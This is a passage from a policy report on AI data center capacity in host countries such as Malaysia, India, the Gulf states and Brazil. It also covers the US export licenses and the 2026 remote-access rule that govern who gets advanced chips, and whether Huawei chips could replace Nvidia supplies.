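These sums are too small for the capacity that companies have announced. Google's project is supposed to start at about 1 GW, which would cost $44 billion to build and fill with AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimates. Its $15 billion would pay for the buildings, power and cooling for that 1 GW without the chips, or for a complete data center of about 340 MW. Google may be planning to spend more on chips later, or to fill the site slowly.

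In December 2025, Microsoft promised to spend $17.5 billion in India over four years, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 for all its Indian businesses, including online shopping. Google and Microsoft together plan to spend a little over $7 billion a year in India. By comparison, America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

Reliance is building its own campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat, on India's west coast, next to its oil refinery and close to its solar projects. It has talked of several gigawatts of capacity. In February 2026, its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said that the first 120 MW or so would open in the second half of the year. Reliance will own the land, power supply and buildings, so India keeps more of the business than it would from a campus that Google runs for itself. Google is also a customer at Jamnagar, where Reliance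 is preparing space for Google's cloud service.

#### A fifth of the world's data

Promoters of Indian data centers often say that the country produces about 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of data center capacity. The 3% figure is plausible. IDCA ranks Japan fifth in the world with 1.7 GW of average use, so India must use less than that, which is under 2.5% of the world total.

The gap doesn't mean that India needs seven times as many data centers. People produce data whenever they watch a video or send a photo, and much of it needs little computing or storage. Foreign data centers also serve Indian users, usually without a noticeable delay. The gap would matter more if India required companies to keep more of their data in the country. Even without such a rule, a large population that is starting to use AI will create demand for local inference.

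India's grid limits how fast the country can build data centers. Solar and wind farms in the west have had to wait for transmission lines, and a new campus has to compete for the same lines and substations. Acquiring land can take years, which is probably part of why Colt's project in Mumbai took six years. State governments can shorten the process for a project they want, as Andhra Pradesh has tried to do in Visakhapatnam. Campaigners there have objected to the amount of water and electricity the data centers would use.

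### Malaysia and its neighbors

Malaysia has approved more data center capacity than any other country covered here. In November 2026 its trade minister counted 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Peak electricity demand in Peninsular Malaysia, where most of the population lives, was about 20,000 MW in 2024. Running all of these data centers at full load would require the country to roughly double its power system.

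The 117 figure counts approved projects, some of which are still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). IDCA ranks Malaysia below Japan, whose data centers use 1.7 GW, so Malaysia's use at most about 7% of the approved power. Cornell's figure of 1,600 MW for Johor alone probably includes buildings that are unfinished or only partly full.

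Developers have a reason to ask for more electricity than they need. A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that operators sign large contracts with power suppliers early to lock in the price, because the likely profit outweighs the penalty for not using the power. The source also said that half of this capacity was for Chinese customers, and that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new American rules. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the gap between approvals and use.

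Investment was still rising before those rules arrived. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data center and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35% of all the investment it approved. Most of the spending comes after approval, so the figure shows what investors planned rather than what they had built.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had together committed about $17 billion to Malaysia by the end of 2024, and Microsoft opened a cloud region there in 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has been a large customer in Johor. The American companies can probably keep building under the new rules, while projects that were counting on Chinese customers will find it harder to borrow. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective".

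Water use and local opposition were already slowing data center construction in Johor. In late 2025 the state stopped approving data centers with less efficient designs because they used too much water. Residents have complained about noise and new power pylons, much as Americans do. Malaysia has also attached strict environmental conditions to its approvals, which weakens the argument that developers can escape such demands by leaving the United States.

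Batam, in Indonesia, takes some of the overflow from Singapore, as Johor does. Microsoft opened a cloud region in Indonesia in 2025 as part of a $1.7 billion plan. Amazon opened one in Thailand the same year and plans to spend more than $5 billion there. TikTok has promised to spend $8.8 billion in Thailand over five years. These are useful regional data centers, but at current prices $5 billion would build only about 110 MW of AI capacity.

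### Brazil

Brazil has plenty of renewable electricity, but wind and solar farms in the northeast sometimes have to cut their output because the power lines to the big cities in the southeast are full. A data center in the northeast could use the unused power without waiting for new long-distance lines, although it would still need a reliable supply on calm nights.

TikTok is the largest customer to try this. In December 2025 it announced an investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) in a data center near the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará, with the first 200 MW due in 2027. The project probably accounts for most of the $41 billion of Chinese projects that Aykut and colleagues counted in Brazil that year. TikTok's local partners are the wind power company Casa dos Ventos and the data center developer Omnia. The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby,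 oppose the project and fear for their water supply in a region with frequent droughts.

The gap between plans and construction is even wider in southern Brazil. Scala Data Centers, a Brazilian developer with American owners, has proposed a 4,750 MW "AI City" in the state of Rio Grande do Sul, with a first phase of 54 MW.

Taxes may hold Brazil back more than power does. A 4% import duty on computers would cost a 1 GW site about $290 million a year, and Brazil's combined taxes on imported servers are much higher than 4%. In September 2025, President Lula issued a temporary decree, Redata, that suspended federal taxes on data center equipment for companies that used clean power, offered 10% of their capacity to the Brazilian market and invested in local research. The decree lapsed in February 2026, after five months, which is too short for developers to plan a two-year project around. The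 lower house of Congress had passed a permanent version, but the Senate had not voted on it.

### Africa and Central Asia

African data centers use about 520 MW on average, less than 1% of the world total, according to IDCA. The stalled 1 GW project in Kenya would have used more power than all the continent's data centers do now. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is installing thousands of Nvidia chips in South Africa, rather than hundreds of thousands. In Central Asia, Kazakhstan signed a preliminary agreement in November 2025 to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips, which would use less than 100 MW. Kazakhstan's grid has struggled with large computing loads before, and in January 2022 the country cut off power to cryptocurrency miners to prevent blackouts. Many of them had moved there from China for the cheap coal power.

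### Which hosts offer American companies a better site

The table gives approximate totals in megawatts. Some figures for operating data centers are average power use, which is lower than installed capacity, so comparisons between countries are only rough.

| Country | Announced or approved | Under construction or just finished | Running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45,000 in the pipeline, adding about 15,000 a year | Part of the pipeline | 29,200 in average use | Haranas; IDCA |
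| UAE | 5,000 at the Abu Dhabi campus | 1,000 at Stargate UAE, with 200 in commissioning; 100 in Ajman | About 400 at the end of 2024, including some unfinished sites | The Straits Times; MEED; Alexander |
| Saudi Arabia | More than 6,000 by 2034 | At least 100 | 467 in early 2026, after adding about 90 a year | Hancock; MEED |
| Qatar | No national total | No national total | About 100 at the end of 2024, including some unfinished sites | Alexander |
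| India | About 2,000 in Visakhapatnam, several thousand in Jamnagar | About 120 in Jamnagar | Less than 1,700 in average use | Company announcements; IDCA |
| Malaysia | 23,500, including running sites | Part of the 23,500 | Less than 1,700 in average use | Mustaffa; IDCA |
| Brazil | About 4,950 at two sites | No national total | Less than 1,700 in average use | Company announcements; IDCA |

The host countries have built only a small part of what they have announced, partly because most of the projects are less than two years old. The low figures are therefore not yet evidence of failure. But none of these countries has a running AI campus as large as New Carlisle, so their gigawatt schedules are probably somewhat optimistic. American schedules are probably optimistic too, if half of the capacity planned for a year can be delayed.

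Malaysia has the best record as a site for American companies. It built a large data center industry from almost nothing in about five years, and the big American cloud companies already use it. They mostly serve customers in Southeast Asia from there, so Malaysia works as a regional base, but it is much less clear that it could replace a site like Texas.

The UAE comes closest to competing with the United States on speed. Its first 200 MW took about as long as a typical American project, despite the war. The UAE is a viable alternative for a project of a few hundred megawatts if the customer accepts the security risk. It hasn't shown that it can supply several gigawatts, and spreading the campus across the country will make that harder.

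India is a credible alternative to the United States for companies that want to serve Indians, who may soon be the largest group of AI users in the world. A company that only wants electricity quickly has little reason to choose India. Brazil is not yet a credible alternative, because its tax law is unsettled and its data centers' biggest customer is Chinese. Qatar has built too little to judge.

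Saudi Arabia has American customers but has not yet delivered much computing power to them. Its first real test will be in June 2027, when Humain is due to have 50 MW ready for an unnamed American customer.

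## How US export licenses decide who gets the chips

Nvidia needs Washington's permission to sell a chip it designed in California to a company in Riyadh, even if the chip is made in Taiwan and never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses that permission. Its licenses determine how many advanced chips many host countries can get, who may own them and, since November 19, 2026, who may rent them.

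### Why American law covers chips made in Taiwan

American export law still applies to American goods after they leave the United States, so a company in Dubai may need a US license to sell an American machine to a buyer in Kazakhstan, or even in Dubai. The law also covers some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule, because the goods are a "direct product" of American technology.

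Advanced AI chips fall under the rule wherever they are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, using machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and chip designers everywhere rely on American design software. In October 2023, BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip companies and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, then needed a US license to deliver to those entities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

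BIS can't repossess a chip from a data center in Johor, and its inspectors can't enter without the host government's consent. Its main enforcement tool is the Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling controlled goods to listed companies without a license. Being listed is a serious threat to a data center company that needs new chips every few years, but a much weaker one to a shell company that wants a single shipment.

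The controls on advanced chips began in October 2022 and originally targeted China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them to deny China technology for modernizing its military. The 2023 changes also required licenses for exports to the Gulf states.

### The first attempt at a worldwide system

The early controls covered buying chips but not renting them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in Malaysia.

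The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the number of chips that most countries could receive. It put 18 close allies in a favored group, kept China and other arms-embargoed countries under a near-total ban, and placed almost every other country, including all the main host countries, in a middle group. Each country in the middle group could have received the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, plus whatever specially approved companies brought in.

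CSIS, a Washington think tank, objected in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the limits would hurt countries such as Malaysia, India and the UAE, which had based their AI plans on getting more compute, and warned that they might turn to Chinese technology instead. CSIS overestimated how fast Malaysia would grow when it predicted that Malaysia would be the world's third-largest data center country by 2026. But its broader point was sound, because a cap on chips would have restricted companies with no connection to China.

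The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, says that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied. BIS also dropped the rule's export category for model weights. That category no longer applies when an American developer copies a model to Abu Dhabi, so the government mainly controls the chips that run the model.

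### The Gulf deals

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, Washington negotiated separately with each Gulf government.

| Date | Host | What Washington allowed or proposed | Share for American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | Up to 500,000 chips a year, in a preliminary agreement | 400,000 a year, with 100,000 for G42 |
| November 2025 | UAE | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 | None |
| November 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain | None |
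| July 2026 | UAE | Easier exports | Not applicable |
| November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 chips | Up to 200,000, in American-owned data centers |

The US approved exports to G42 and Humain of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. The GB300 is a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, and in the 8-bit arithmetic commonly used for AI, it is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Each company's chips therefore equal about 88,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule's cap would have allowed a whole country, so the Gulf did better by negotiating.

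The approvals still cover only a small share of the chips the companies want. The 35,000 chips approved for Humain are 6% of the 600,000 it has agreed to buy. At a little over 100 kilowatts for each 72-chip rack, they would need roughly 50 MW, about a quarter of the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE.

Qatar, by contrast, has too little capacity. By the same calculation, 300,000 chips would need more than 400 MW, about four times what it had installed or under construction at the end of 2024.

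Non-American data centers could get at least 100,000 of Qatar's chips, a third of the total, while G42 could get a fifth of the UAE's yearly supply. Both agreements set maximums but don't guarantee deliveries, and approvals can be much lower. Six months after a proposal to allow G42 100,000 chips a year, the US government approved 35,000.

### The new rule on renting

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, ended most of China's freedom to rent AI chips in overseas data centers. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". White House involvement could make the policy harder to predict from BIS's past decisions.

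BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a worldwide license requirement. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a license if they know the center will supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

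The requirement also applies if the data center changes its customers later. Suppose a Thai company buys chips to serve Thai banks, loses those customers and wants to rent the chips to Alibaba. It would need a license even though the original sale was legal. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds even for an owner that took no part in the original sale.

BIS will decide these applications case by case, so it may approve some, but applicants can't know in advance what it will accept. BIS's January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also made the agency more flexible about some direct sales to China by changing how it reviews applications for certain chips. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get permission to buy an older chip than to rent a newer one abroad.

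#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", so an operator could keep its existing chips running but might not be able to buy more.

Operators may also face questions about past rentals, because BIS might treat some from before November 2026 as unlawful despite its 2009 and 2014 opinions. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies.

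#### The exemption for recommender systems

A data center doesn't need this license for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers this software less of a threat to national security. ByteDance probably benefits most, because its TikTok app depends on recommendations and it rents a lot of data center capacity in Southeast Asia.

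This exemption could be difficult to police, because the GPUs that rank videos can also train a language model. BIS requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, but an operator would also need to know what its customers' software is doing.

### How many chips reach the threshold

BIS counts computing power as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A data center reaches the threshold with about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824).

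Many chips can work on numbers of several bit lengths, and a chip's TPP is the highest result among them. Nvidia often advertises a faster speed in its data sheets for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but TPP uses the ordinary "dense" speed. Using the sparse figure for the H100 would wrongly halve the calculated number of chips.

| Nvidia chip | Dense speed that sets the rating | TPP per chip | Chips to reach 12,000,000 |
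|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 9,000 trillion at 4 bits | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 (Blackwell, in 72-chip racks) | 10,000 trillion at 4 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 (later Blackwell, in 72-chip racks) | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three racks, so a Chinese company could rent less than half a percent of a 100 MW AI data center before the operator needed a license. The threshold is also stricter for the newest chips than it looks. At 8-bit precision, 200 GB300s do only about two-thirds as much work as 758 H100s, because the GB300's high rating comes from its speed at 4-bit precision.

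The permitted amount is still enough for some serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia made for China with the same processing speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. Running continuously, 758 H100s could do that work in about five months. But V3 is two years old, and the largest training run that Epoch AI projects for 2027 would use about 3,300 times as many chips.

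Recent rentals were well above the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, about seven times the limit for B200s. Tencent arranged to use 15,000 B200s, 45 times the limit, through a Japanese cloud company. The Japanese case shows why Washington applied this part of the rule worldwide.

BIS adds up the compute at "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by renting 300 B200s in each of ten linked data centers. Separate small rentals may still be possible, and they would suit inference better than training. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train more at home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

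### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States and foreign subsidiaries of American parents are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided the exporter files monthly reports. The worldwide requirement still limits how American companies can serve Chinese customers. It would apply, for example, if Microsoft wanted to supply a Chinese company with more than 12,000,000 TPP from Malaysia.

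TikTok may avoid the rental license for its planned data center in Brazil if it uses the site for recommendations. But the supplier would still need a license to send advanced chips there, because neither TikTok's Chinese parent nor its Brazilian partners are American.

An Indian company can buy Nvidia chips for its own use without a US license, because India is neither one of the five countries nor in the older groups that need licenses. The company needs a license only if it supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies or others on the restricted list. Ending the Diffusion Rule also removed the cap that would have applied to India.

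| Location of data center | Chips for a local company | Chips for an American company |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore, Brazil | License required | Exempt, with monthly reports |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Permission under terms negotiated with Washington, which are easier for the UAE since July 2026 | Permission under the same negotiated terms, with large shares set aside in the UAE and Qatar |
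| India | No license for ordinary use | No license for ordinary use |

These controls would still apply to chips designed locally. Foundries have to presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data center, and therefore restricted, unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. A Malaysian start-up, for example, would find it harder to have TSMC make an AI chip it had designed without an American license.

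#### Penalties for governments

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Possible penalties include restrictions on imports from the country, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also blacklist the companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them.

Import restrictions are the most powerful of these threats, because they could hurt industries that have nothing to do with data centers. Malaysia sells tens of billions of dollars of goods to the United States each year. A government might accept losing some Chinese data center customers, but it would be much more reluctant to risk its electronics exports.

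### The first two weeks

Nvidia was already trying to reduce Chinese use of its partners' data centers. In early November it had set a quota requiring at least 51% of the business to be non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A partner could have met that quota while renting nearly half of its capacity to Chinese companies. The government's threshold cut the share those companies could rent without a license to almost nothing at a large site.

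A week after the rule took effect, news came that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro informed their customers there, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia had little choice about shipments to local buyers, because new ones needed licenses that nobody had had time to get. Qualifying shipments already in transit have until December 21 to arrive.

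Banks were also quick to hold back about $500 million in loans to the cloud company Aolani, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which summarized Financial Times reporting. One executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a license. More Nvidia GPUs appeared for resale, presumably because some owners expected to lose customers.

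By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the rule. At ordinary prices, that would pay for about one gigawatt of computing for a year. That is a large amount for Southeast Asia, but some of the business will come back if BIS issues licenses before February.

Malaysia said its data centers had to comply with the American rules but asked Washington for clarification, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 24, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. In response, Mustaffa reports, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centers not to host or serve any of the seven. The ministry said Malaysia would not let itself be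 used to evade export controls.

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion ($15 billion) of approved projects, while China and Singapore had about RM38 billion each. Singapore's government also chose to cooperate with the United States on chip enforcement, and it has its own investigation into Megaspeed.

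### What the American exemption does to local companies

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company, neither of which has Chinese customers, each want 10,000 GB300s for data centers in Johor. Microsoft can order them at once. The Malaysian company needs a license, so it has to show BIS who owns it and who its customers are, then wait for a decision that could go against it. The only reason for the difference is where the companies are based. A company from Japan or Germany would also need a license.

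Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that waiting six months for a license would cost the Malaysian company about twice what it could gain from a $30 discount on each megawatt-hour, while Microsoft would keep the full benefit of cheap power. Banks would also charge the company more for loans, or refuse to lend until it had the license.

The Malaysian company could instead put up the building and lease it to Microsoft, which would bring its own chips. That is safer business, but the company would then be renting out space rather than selling computing power. The exemption thus encourages the arrangement skeptics already expected, in which local companies supply the land and electricity and Americans own the computers.

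President Trump's proposed tax could instead push American companies to rent from local owners. But local owners in these five countries now need licenses to get the chips, so American companies would have trouble both building and renting there.

### Permission to train, and permission to continue

Before November 2026, Southeast Asia had partly passed the developer test, mainly for Chinese companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in the region. These non-American companies could rent clusters that they couldn't legally buy. The new threshold largely prevents such rentals unless BIS approves individual projects.

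Local developers in the five countries can still apply for chips, but a developer that wants a cluster for several months can't base its plans on a license it may not get. The Gulf's developers have clearer terms. G42's approved chips, equal to about 88,000 H100s, could train a capable model but are only about 3.5% of what Epoch AI expects the largest training run of 2027 to need. If G42 received the proposed 100,000 chips a year, each year's supply would equal about 250,000 H100s, or more as Nvidia's chips improve. That could support a serious developer but probably not one at the frontier.

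India has the most legal freedom to develop its own models. An Indian company with enough money and electricity could in principle order a frontier-sized cluster without an export license. But India's largest projects so far depend on American cloud companies. The first 120 MW at Jamnagar would hold fewer than 90,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

No host passes the independence test with American chips. Washington stopped most new supplies to local buyers in four Southeast Asian countries within about a week, without having to reject any license applications. A host could refuse to cooperate and keep its existing chips running for several years, even for Chinese customers, but it would have to find another supplier before the chips wore out.

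India could lose its freedom to buy chips without a license just as quickly. The Commerce Secretary doesn't have to ask Congress before adding it to the list of countries that need licenses, and the rule doesn't guarantee advance notice to any government.

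## Whether host countries can turn to China instead

China is the only country besides the United States that has large companies in every layer of AI, from chips and cloud services to leading models. A host country that lost its American supply would therefore look to China first. Several host governments want to buy from both countries anyway, because they expect better terms when suppliers compete and don't want one foreign government to be able to cut them off.

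### What the host governments want

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on December 1, 2026, that he was willing to accept Washington's condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. But he refused to let the condition stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. "We do not agree with that," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The condition applies to chip factories and is separate from the November license rules, which Malaysia has told its data centers to follow.

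Malaysia's plan for a government AI system shows what a country can gain by dealing with both the United States and China. In September 2026, the government was leaning toward Huawei chips for the 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million) project, which is meant to give Malaysia more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Washington had warned in 2025 that using the chip under consideration, the Ascend 910C, anywhere could violate American export rules, as Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

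In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Anwar to ask for a role for American companies. Rubio said Malaysia could make room for Americans too, since it had let Huawei help build its 5G phone network after first hiring the Swedish company Ericsson. In November, the United States offered $50 million in financing, plus training and technical help, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026).

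By December 9, Malaysia was preparing to build two AI systems, one with Chinese technology and one with American, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). IBM would lead the American group, which includes Nvidia and Amazon, and US chip restrictions would not affect the project. Officials were unhappy about the American request and still had to decide which government data, some of it classified, to put in each system, according to 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report that Free Malaysia Today also used.

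Malaysia got American money and a promise of chips without giving up Huawei. But the $50 million is only about a tenth of the project's budget, and would buy about 1,250 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each. Malaysia will also have to run two systems instead of one.

Egypt may get a similar benefit. Huawei is competing to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration has been working on a rival offer, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026).

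The Gulf states also want to deal with both powers, but have found it harder to do so in AI. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, said in 2022 that the country had no interest in choosing sides between great powers. A year later, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that his company "cannot work with both sides."

In 2023 Saudi Arabia's foreign minister, Faisal bin Farhan, rejected the idea of a "zero-sum game" between the United States and China. But in 2024 the head of Alat, a Saudi state investment company, said the company would pull out of China if Washington asked. Saudi Arabia and the UAE still trade heavily with China, but their largest AI companies have chosen to rely on American chips.

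India has more reason to keep China out, because the two countries dispute their border and fought there in 2020. India banned TikTok that year and later left Huawei out of its 5G trials. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in 2022 that India didn't have to join either an American or a Chinese camp. For AI, staying out of both camps mostly means building up Indian suppliers, so India can't credibly threaten to buy from Huawei.

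Brazil is much more open to China. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited a Huawei research center in Shanghai in 2023 and said nobody would stop Brazil from improving its relations with China. TikTok's planned data center in Ceará fits that policy.

### How many chips China can spare

China makes too few AI chips to replace American supplies in the host countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

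Other Chinese companies add a little. Cambricon was aiming to produce 500,000 chips in 2026, but it depends on the same Chinese foundry as Huawei and needs scarce memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces 80% of Chinese companies' AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the 300,000 American chips in Qatar's agreement were GB300s, they would equal 750,000 H100s, or about two-thirds of China's output for the year.

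These estimates could be far off. In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. But even if Epoch AI's 2026 estimate were also four times too low, Huawei would produce less than a sixth as much computing power as Nvidia.

#### Demand inside China

Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, though DeepSeek may not receive them all in one year.

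Beijing's policy adds to Chinese demand for domestic chips. By the time President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips instead, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press article. If Beijing let its companies import more from Nvidia, Huawei would have more chips to sell abroad.

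China probably exports a very small share of the AI chips it makes, judging by the public record, which consists mostly of plans. Nobody has published a count. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but her ministry withdrew the statement a day later. In June 2026, Huawei's cloud business in Latin America was studying whether to use the newest Ascend chips there, but gave no date (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

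Huawei may also struggle to keep supplying the 910C, the chip Malaysia was considering. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 of them in 2026, using foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. China makes little of this memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied only on Chinese memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026.

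#### Speed and price

The Ascend 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 does nearly seven times as many as the 950DT at 4-bit precision. Epoch AI guesses that the 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At those prices, a buyer would pay around 3.4 times as much for the same amount of 4-bit calculation on the 950DT.

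Huawei's chips do better when memory speed matters more than calculation speed, as when a model generates a long answer. The 950DT moves data to and from memory half as fast as a B300, so at half the price it gives the same memory speed per dollar. Running models for users is therefore the best use for Chinese chips abroad. Training is much harder, partly because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

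### Whether cheap power makes up for less efficient chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog describes power consumption as a shortcoming of Huawei's large systems. Countries with plenty of cheap power can tolerate this more easily.

SemiAnalysis compared two complete systems in April 2025. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, can do about 300 quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second and draws 559 kilowatts. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack can do 180 quadrillion and draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same output.

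The table compares 100 MW of Nvidia systems with the 230 MW of Huawei systems that would match them. It uses Epoch AI's figures for the utilization, overhead and construction cost of a typical American data center.

| Yearly cost for equal output | Nvidia, 100 MW | Huawei, 230 MW | Extra cost of Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the US price of 8.3 cents per kWh | $59 million | $136 million | $77 million |
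| Electricity at the Saudi cloud tariff of 4.8 cents | $34 million | $78 million | $44 million |
| Electricity at the Saudi heavy-user tariff of 3.2 cents | $23 million | $52 million | $29 million |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | $182 million | $419 million | $237 million |

At 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, Huawei's electricity bill in Saudi Arabia would be slightly lower than Nvidia's in the United States. Cheap power therefore removes most of the disadvantage people usually mention, Huawei's higher electricity use. But Huawei's systems also need a data center more than twice as large, which costs far more than the extra electricity. Even if power were free, the operator would pay $237 million a year more, not counting the chips.

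At the Saudi cloud tariff, the total penalty for using Huawei instead of Nvidia is about $281 million a year. The Nvidia hardware would cost about $720 million a year, so Huawei would have to charge almost 40% less for the same computing power to match Nvidia's overall cost. A host that can buy from Nvidia therefore has little financial reason to choose Huawei, but one that can't could afford to run Huawei's chips if it has spare power and can build cheaply.

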